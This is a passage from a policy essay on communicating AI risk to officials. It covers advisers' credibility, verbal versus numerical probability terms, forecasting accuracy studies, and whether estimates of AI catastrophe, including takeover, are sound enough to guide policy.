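Christiano has also become more outspoken. On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three, and called the figures subjective. By November his estimate of the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10%, and he wanted AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about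 10%*, reported that Christiano stressed he was speaking as a private citizen. This makes clear that the board hasn't endorsed the number, but the headline still identified him as a board member.

### The Horizon fellows and their funder

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks, usually for a year or two. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows working on AI in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on the House and Senate committees that deal with AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first cohort.

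Scientific societies have paid for researchers to spend a year in Congress since 1973, because congressional offices are short of technical expertise. Critics of Horizon worried specifically that one donor with firm views about AI catastrophe was paying for advisers in many of the offices that would write the rules on AI. They feared this would shift legislators' attention from present dangers, such as discrimination, to speculative ones. Some also pointed out that the donor had links to leading AI companies, which might benefit from strict licensing.

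Horizon has answered that it takes no policy positions and that its funders don't choose fellows or placements. This addresses the suspicion that Open Philanthropy gives the fellows orders, but it doesn't fully address the concern about selection. A programme that recruits people who already worry about catastrophic risk can change what Congress hears even if the fellows are sincere and nobody gives them instructions.

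A list of who funded which fellows can't settle whether that happened. Better evidence would be a bill or briefing in which a fellow had left out arguments the office needed. A fellow who acted as an honest broker would have done the job properly, whoever paid the salary.

Later criticism focused on Horizon's social ties rather than its funder. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that a co-founder and a senior director of Horizon had both worked at a Georgetown University think tank. The think tank's founder, Jason Matheny, later ran the RAND Corporation and had been described as a "luminary" among effective altruists. This criticism casts suspicion on fellows because two people who run their fellowship once worked at a think tank Matheny founded. Such links can show where ideas and money come from,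 but they reveal almost nothing about the quality of one fellow's advice.

Sacks made the broadest version of the charge. According to Roytburg (2025) in Fortune, he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. If people come to believe this, they may see anyone who has taken a grant from such a donor as part of the campaign.

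### Does advocacy cost scientists credibility?

These cases show what people complained about, but they are few, and the complaints came mostly from anonymous or hostile sources. Experiments are a cleaner test because researchers can change what a scientist says and hold everything else constant. Most of these experiments are about climate change and Covid-19.

For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him, then asked them to rate his credibility. The posts ranged from plain information to open advocacy. One reported a finding, one described the risks of climate change, and one set out the pros and cons of possible solutions. The other three called for action in general, for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power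 plants, or for more nuclear power plants.

The scientist's credibility was about equally high for five of the six posts and fell only when he called for nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists as a group didn't differ significantly between the posts. It is surprising that his credibility didn't fall when he called for limits on coal plants, since that was also a specific policy and was politically disputed in the United States at the time. Specificity alone therefore can't explain the drop for the nuclear post. People may have disliked nuclear power, or not expected a climate scientist to recommend it.

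The experiment was too small to rule out a minor penalty for advocacy. With roughly 200 people reading each post, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more between two posts. Any smaller penalties could add up over a career of public statements.

Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) found a much worse effect in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. The journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. The following summer, Zhang ran a preregistered experiment with 4,260 Americans. Some read about the endorsement, and others read about the journal's new visual design.

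Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted Nature far less. They were arguably the readers who most needed the journal's vaccine information, but when Zhang offered participants articles on Covid vaccines, they requested Nature's more than a third less often than Trump supporters in the comparison group. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

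Zhang studied a famous journal, and people might judge individual scientists less harshly. Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg (2024) tested this in *Politicized Scientists* by having roughly 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists rate invented academics with different political leanings. Raters found the politically neutral academics the most credible. Academics with more strongly political posts lost more credibility, especially among raters with opposing politics.

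Surveys suggest that the public doesn't object in principle to scientists giving policy advice. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, whose trust in scientists was moderately high, averaging 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 52% wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking, and only 23% thought scientists should not advocate specific policies. Americans were more divided in a late 2024 Pew Research Center survey, with 51% wanting scientists to take an active role in policy debates and 48% wanting them to stick to establishing facts. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to favor an active role. These surveys were about scientists in general, and people may feel differently when a particular scientist argues against a policy they like.

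The results conflict less than they seem to, because recommending a policy is different from endorsing a candidate. Someone who recommends limits on coal plants is giving an opinion on a subject they have studied, and a reader can disagree with the limits and still believe the measurements. A scientist who endorses a candidate is siding against half the country on a choice in which they have no special expertise, and people who see the scientist as an opponent may start to doubt the measurements too.

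### How officials differ from the public

The nearest equivalent of Kotcher's coal post is an AI researcher's recommendation to a committee that developers report serious accidents. Judging by that experiment, making it should do little harm to the researcher's credibility. A statement that AI will probably kill everyone may be more like the nuclear post, because listeners could find it unwelcome or odd, but these experiments didn't test such a statement.

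Burns's removal looks more like Zhang's result. He hadn't endorsed a candidate, but his employer's quarrel with the administration had made the name "Anthropic" something like a party label. The comparison is loose, since a few officials in one White House are not a random sample, but it fits the reported facts better than the explanation that officials disliked researchers with opinions.

Officials also know more about the person than the participants in these studies did. Someone who reads one Facebook post by a stranger has little else to go on, but a minister's office can read an adviser's research, talk to former colleagues and watch how the adviser behaves over several months. A published opinion should therefore matter less over time, which is consistent with Christiano's years at the centre.

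Officials also have a reason to be stricter than the public, because they have to consider what other people will think. A minister might trust a researcher completely and still refuse to let them chair a review, because an opposition politician would read out the researcher's old posts in Parliament. An appointment depends heavily on whether an official will risk their own reputation on the researcher seeming neutral to everyone else. The experiments didn't test this, because they measured only whether people believed a scientist.

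Much of this could change if AI risk becomes a party issue. People would start to treat what now counts as expert advice as a party endorsement, and they would hold against researchers things published years before, when neither party cared about the issue.

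## Do officials use uncertainty better when it comes as numbers or as words?

A researcher used to LessWrong's habits would put the chance of an event at "15%", while most officials would call it "unlikely". Experiments so far suggest that readers understand an estimate better when it includes a number. People who produce estimates tend to be overconfident whether they use numbers or words, and untrained people may do slightly worse with numbers.

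*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes how American intelligence officials discovered by accident that they meant different things by the same phrase. In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, on which Sherman Kent sat, warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was a "serious possibility" that year. A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

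A decade later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff used a similar phrase in a written report to President Kennedy, giving a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro "a fair chance of success". They had privately put the chance at about 30%, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The general who wrote the phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. Had the report said "30%", he would have known what his advisers thought, though nobody can know whether that would have stopped him.

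Kent's remedy was a chart that assigned a range of odds to each of five phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues pinned the chart to their office walls and others laughed at it. The chart had no phrase for a 15% risk, because "almost certainly not" stopped at about 12% and "probably not" started at about 20%.

### The official dictionaries

American intelligence agencies eventually adopted something close to what Kent wanted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. The directive requires analysts to describe likelihood with one of seven terms (or a listed synonym), each tied to a range of probabilities. Such standard vocabulary is called estimative language. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate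 science for governments, has a similar scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out for the scientists who write the panel's reports.

| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
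| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

Several words appear in both scales with different meanings. A 15% risk is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst and "unlikely" to a climate scientist. An analyst who reads "unlikely" in a climate report and applies the intelligence definition will think the risk is at least 20%. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "likely" and "very likely" are both correct descriptions of a 95% chance.

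Both institutions separate likelihood from confidence, which is how well supported the judgement is. If a researcher puts a risk at 15% on very little evidence and writes "low confidence", a hurried reader may think the risk itself is low. ICD 203 therefore forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But it never defined the confidence levels, and according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, agencies have struggled to apply the guidance because of this omission.

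A dictionary of probability terms only works if readers use its definitions, and mostly they don't. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), by David Budescu and colleagues, reports how members of the public in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, interpreted sentences from IPCC reports. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meanings, and they told the terms apart better, when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

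Another approach is to build word lists from evidence of how people already use the terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood their lists better than those from the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn, however, that readers may still interpret a term differently depending on how serious the consequences sound. "Unlikely" may mean one thing in a sentence about rain and another in a sentence about human extinction. Where the evidence allows, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range such as 90–95% without the word.

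### What a misread word costs

Suppose an AI system that handles benefit payments has a 15% chance of failing next year. A failure would cost £100 million, and a backup system that prevents the loss costs £10 million. An adviser writes that a failure is "unlikely". One official takes this to mean 5%. Another, who used to work in intelligence, takes it to mean 30%.

The usual measure of such errors is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who answers "50%" to every question scores 0.25. If the real chance is p and the official believes it is q, the score to expect on average is:

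p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), is unavoidable, because even someone who knows the true probability doesn't know whether the system will fail. Here it is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The second term is the extra error from misreading the word. It is 0.10² = 0.01 for the official who believes 5% and 0.15² = 0.0225 for the one who believes 30%.

The official with the smaller error makes the worse decision. Spending £10 million on the backup to avoid a £100 million loss makes sense if the chance of the loss is above 10%. The official who believes the chance is 5% expects to lose only £5 million without the backup, and so doesn't buy it. The real expected loss is £15 million, so this decision costs £5 million on average. The official who believes the chance is 30% buys the backup, as someone who had read "15%" would have done. If the backup had cost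 £20 million, the second official would have chosen wrongly. A misreading does practical harm only when it changes whether the reader acts, and the adviser often doesn't know how high the probability must be for the reader to act.

Kent described a related problem in a footnote. A 30% chance of something important matters a great deal, but an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than they mean to. The only solution Kent offered was to use more words.

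### Reading an estimate and making one

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) made the most direct comparison of numbers and words among officials in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They gave hypothetical decisions to 407 students at two military colleges, mostly American officers at about the rank of colonel. In one scenario, the Islamic State was holding three aid workers in Syria and special forces had a plan to rescue them. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the suspected building and that, if they were there, the soldiers were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Each official then rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information on a seven-point scale.

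Numbers made officials more cautious than words did. Among 199 officials at one college, average support for a raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. A sample of 1,458 people recruited online was also more reluctant to act when given numbers.

The other 208 officials considered several versions of the hostage rescue, a drone strike and a programme of military aid. Across all of these, numbers made no significant difference to their support for acting. But in the only version of the rescue that the first group had seen, numbers lowered the second group's support too, by 0.92 points. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the scenario than on which officials took part.

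Arithmetic may explain some of the officials' caution when they were given numbers. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are in the building and an 80% chance of saving them if they are, the raid has about a 52% chance of success. "Likely" and "very likely" sound much better than 52%, and officials can't multiply them. The experiment doesn't show whether officials did this calculation or were just wary of acting on numbers. Caution also isn't always an improvement. An official who reads "15%" in a warning about AI may also decide to wait for more information, which is sensible only if there is time.

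Officials made less accurate estimates in numbers than in words. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues put 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, to the 208 officials and to 1,561 people online. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The officials who used percentages had 14% worse Brier scores, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Someone who is nearly sure may write "95%" in a blank space but pick "very likely" from a list. The worst estimators accounted for most of the gap, and there was no significant difference among the better half of participants.

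Officials can be overconfident even when they use words. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected about 63,000 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. He tested their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. In the groups that used words, statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. When officials were completely sure, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

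The officials gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, which shows they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out most of its benefit. About two-thirds of those who gave numbers would have scored better by answering "50%" to everything.

They also tended to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State, and others for the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. An adviser who asks a minister only how likely a model is to be dangerous may therefore get a higher figure than one who also asks how likely it is to be safe.

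Brief training helped a little. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence before they started had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not. Even with the training, their score was worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering "50%".

Officials gave these survey answers quickly, and they take more care over real reports. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman suggests that an agency's review process may correct its staff's overconfidence, and even overcorrect it. This is some reassurance about written assessments, but less about hurried decisions by ministers or generals.

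### How much accuracy do words throw away?

Intelligence officials could reasonably reply that nobody can forecast world politics to the nearest percentage point. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers answering 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range for the matching verbal category, then calculated how much this worsened the Brier scores.

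| Categories | All forecasters | Top 2% ("superforecasters") |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven terms | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Three (low, moderate or high confidence) | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Two (as when analysts write only "we judge") | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |

The percentages for the superforecasters look large partly because their scores were so good to begin with. For everyone else, rounding to ICD 203's seven terms made almost no difference to accuracy. The average Brier score was 0.153, so a loss of 0.7% is about 0.001. In the benefits example, the official who read "unlikely" as 5% added 0.01, roughly ten times as much. The rounding calculation assumed that everyone takes a word to mean the middle of its official range, but Budescu's readers did not. With a seven-term scale, misreading is probably a much bigger problem than rounding.

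However, analysts may not use all seven terms. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used ICD 203's framework, and that analysts often just write "likely" or "unlikely". If so, many reports are closer to the table's two-category row, where the losses are large even for ordinary forecasters.

Precision matters most for small risks, at least when the forecaster is good. Grouping everything from 0 to 14% into one category called "remote" made the superforecasters' scores for those forecasts 86% worse on average. This rounding turns both a 1% risk and a 13% risk into 7%, although they would justify very different precautions. Among all forecasters, the results in this range were mixed, and scores on the typical question improved slightly after rounding. Such precision is therefore worth very little from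 someone with no record of accuracy.

The forecasts were about events 76 days away on average, and every question had a clear answer by the end of the tournament. The results provide little evidence about forecasts of events decades away, and they don't address whether anyone can give AI catastrophe a sound probability at all.

### Officials' reasons for preferring words

The most common objection to numbers is that they imply false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, other than in the analyst's greater conviction. The National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that numbers would suggest more rigour than it intended. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, but it told its analysts in a 2015 memo that it did not condone them.

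The evidence supports half of this objection. Officials who read "65%" in the hostage experiment were not keener to act or less interested in more information, as they should have been if numbers gave them a false sense of rigour. But Lowenthal had a point about fine distinctions. In the tournament data, forecasters as a group could reliably use only about six categories on the average question, each about 16 percentage points wide. The average superforecaster could use about 11 categories. So it is usually reasonable to write "about 60%" but not "62%".

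Giving a range is an easy way to avoid appearing precise, and it seems to reduce trust only a little. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. They added uncertainty to figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The participants were members of the public reading about present facts, so a minister reading a forecast might react differently.

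Officials are less open about their second reason, which is to avoid blame. An analyst who writes that an attack is "possible" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Kent thought his colleagues chose such phrases, consciously or not, to escape responsibility. American intelligence agencies have also traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

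Advisers have reason to fear being blamed for a number. If an adviser gives a 15% chance of a disaster and it happens, newspapers will report that the adviser thought it wouldn't. A single outcome can't show that the adviser was wrong, since events with a 15% chance should happen about once in seven times. A long record of forecasts would be a good defence, but an adviser can build one only by writing down numbers. The experiments don't settle how much fear of blame distorts estimates, because nobody's career depended on the answers. In the second experiment, Friedman and colleagues considered whether people using numbers would hedge to protect themselves and found the opposite, but people in a real agency might well hedge.

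Vague words also make it easier for a group to agree. The board members who privately put the odds on Yugoslavia anywhere from 20% to 80% could all sign "serious possibility", and they would have argued for much longer over a percentage. This is an advantage for a committee with a deadline, and none of these experiments measured it. But it misleads readers into thinking the experts agreed on the odds.

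A committee can avoid this and still finish on time. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest asking each author to write down an estimate before the discussion starts, so that disagreements come out before the group settles on a single view. The final text can then report the range of estimates. American intelligence agencies published their disagreement in their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the NSA had only "moderate confidence".

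## Are probabilities of AI catastrophe sound enough to guide policy?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by waiting for the outcome, as the Good Judgment tournament did with its questions. Published estimates of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 100 or more, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. The estimates are good enough to justify a government's attention and can help it choose cheap precautions, but are too unreliable to write into law.

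### One researcher, several honest answers

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build AI beyond human ability within ten years. If that happens, the researcher sees a 40% chance that people lose control of it, and if they do, a 50% chance that this ends in catastrophe. (All these figures are invented.) The chance of all three is:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12

The researcher can therefore truthfully tell a minister "12%". If the minister asks how dangerous such AI would be once it arrived, the 60% no longer applies and the answer is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The chance of losing control in this scenario, whatever happens afterwards, is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. A newspaper that printed all three figures would make the researcher look inconsistent.

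The relevant figure depends on the decision. A minister considering whether to let companies build such AI needs the 20%, while one planning for the next decade's emergencies needs the 12%. Neither figure includes other routes to catastrophe, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a virus.

Public statements of p(doom) rarely come with this much detail. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates ranging from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to AI scientist Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives 10–25% for a "catastrophic outcome".

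The same article, which is about AI killing everyone, includes a chart in which false information has a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. In the study behind the chart, a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

### What the surveys and tournaments found

For years the most quoted figures came from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the main machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in its 2023 survey. Those questioned specifically about extinction were asked for one of three probabilities: that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", that humans' inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, or that future AI advances would cause it within 100 years.

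The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. The 10% was for extinction caused by losing control of AI, which can't be more likely than extinction from all AI advances, because it is only one of the ways they could cause it. Different people answered each question, so the group's answers were inconsistent even though no individual contradicted themselves. Many respondents may not have thought much about the subject before. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many machine learning experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety.

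In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, who had done well in earlier tournaments. They spent months trying to change each other's minds, with prize money for succeeding. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust probability estimates of AI catastrophe, but their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) calls the tournament the best exercise of its kind.

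The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and hardly anyone in either group changed their mind. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more.

By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But across all the short-range questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on extinction, so a minister can't use the scores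 to judge whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth. The results do weaken the case for the lower figure to the extent that it depended on AI improving slowly.

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, makes that dependence explicit. It regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute reports what they thought in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant. In the "rapid" one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

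| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Redefining the event changes the estimates even more. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

Even professional forecasters can mix up these quantities. The institute revised its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after outside critics noticed that it had misreported a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements. The medians also leave out both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounted for about half the variation in the experts' forecasts.

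*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the chart in Scribner's article, contains some of the highest recent figures. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming governments and companies took no new precautions. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest average, at 21.5%.

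"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. This panel's figures are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's median expert put the chance of the 50-death event by 2031 at no more than one in four, counting every kind of AI failure. This panel gave almost as high a figure to a single kind of risk, even though its threshold for deaths was a million. Perhaps its members were thinking mainly of financial losses or damage to democracy.

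Saeri and colleagues are mostly careful with their figures. They describe them as a summary of what experts believe, not of how often such catastrophes happen, and warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. They didn't ask for the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and the 18 figures shouldn't be added up to estimate it. But their introduction gives the persuasion tournament's estimate of extinction as roughly 3%, which is the experts' median, and omits the superforecasters' 0.38%.

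### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers making such forecasts, but they object to governments acting on them. A state that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and an expert's estimate of 10% isn't one unless the expert can show how they arrived at it.

Most estimates of risk come from counting past events. A car insurer, for example, counts accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction through AI has no reference class. People have tried using extinct animals or the industrial revolution as one, but neither provides much evidence about whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent machine.

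A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their size increases, so they can estimate how often one that large should occur. There is no accepted theory of this kind for technology and politics.

The remaining reason to trust these probabilities is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a superb record on elections is no reason to believe someone who predicts that aliens will land next year, because the two subjects have nothing in common. They also show that a track record is no guide to whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks.

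In their proof, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. When an event's true probability p is below 1%, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)² on average, which is at most 0.0001. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so the average difference over all events is about 0.0000003. Luck moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart.

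This is a strong reason not to rely on the difference between 0.38% and 0.01%, but it matters less for estimates of 10% or 20%. If someone habitually says "10%" about things that almost never happen, you can detect the error after a hundred such forecasts, because about ten of them should have come true. The problem with the larger figures, as with the aliens, is that nobody has shown that skill at forecasting AI test scores carries over to forecasting extinction. The tournament's follow-up found no sign that it does.

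Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and because in some circles a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a forecast about something with no reference class.

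### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

A government's decisions imply a probability of AI catastrophe even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would halve the chance of an AI disaster that would cost £100 billion. The measure pays for itself only if the chance of the disaster is above 2%, since half of 2% of £100 billion is £1 billion. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is implicitly assuming that the chance is lower than that.

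Now suppose that experts' estimates of this disaster range from 0.4% to 10%. They don't settle the matter, because the break-even probability of 2% falls within that range. But if the measure cost only £100 million, it would pay for itself at 0.2%, so every expert's estimate would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and still help if the risk is negligible. It is hard to check whether a policy meets the first condition without knowing the range.

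An expected-loss calculation stops being useful when the loss is extinction. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, it is so large that even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify almost any measure to prevent it, and it no longer matters whether the probability is 10% or 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational, however unlikely it is that God exists, because the stakes are infinite.

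Leaving out the numbers would also hide how much Yampolskiy and the superforecasters disagree, just as the phrase "serious possibility" hid the disagreement among Kent's colleagues. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers make people accountable, because others can track whose forecasts about AI progress come true. This is a good argument for forecasting AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of, but a much weaker one for estimating p(doom).

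### What the numbers are good for

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, usually puts the risk at 10–20%, but in August 2026 he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", Scribner reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that the figure wasn't based on science or research. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of an interview with the Guardian that October, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

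Hinton's argument doesn't depend on the number being scientific, though Huang is right that it isn't. Most people would also stay out of the car at 2%. A speaker only has to show that a risk isn't negligible to get it onto the political agenda, and even the superforecasters' figure does that, because a 0.38% chance of everyone dying is equivalent to an average of about 30 million deaths.

A guess should still be labelled as one, and Hinton hasn't always described the range of opinion accurately. In 2025, Fortune quoted him as saying that pretty much all experts could agree that the chance of AI taking over was very likely between 1% and 99%. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction was below 1%. They were answering a narrower question, but such a low figure makes that broad agreement doubtful.

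Setting an agenda may not require a probability. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without saying how likely it was. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement, but they prefer its bluntness to what they call a "charade of quantification".

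Cost-benefit analysis requires more than agenda-setting does. The £100 million measure shows that rough estimates can be enough when a precaution is cheap, but when the costs and benefits are close, experts disagree far too widely for their estimates to decide the matter. An analyst also has to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't include. Saeri and colleagues did ask experts about this, and their figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% with "pragmatic mitigations". But the researchers deliberately kept the description of those mitigations brief, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and a finance ministry can't work out what they would cost.

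Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against a legal threshold. Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would probably require action. They also say that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes in how they defined harm could move a risk across it. A law that banned any AI model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would have the same weakness. The developer would hire a forecaster who said 0.3%, its critics would find one who said 12%, and a court would have no way to choose between them. Lawmakers would do better to base the rule on something two laboratories can both measure, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack.

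### How the International AI Safety Report handles it

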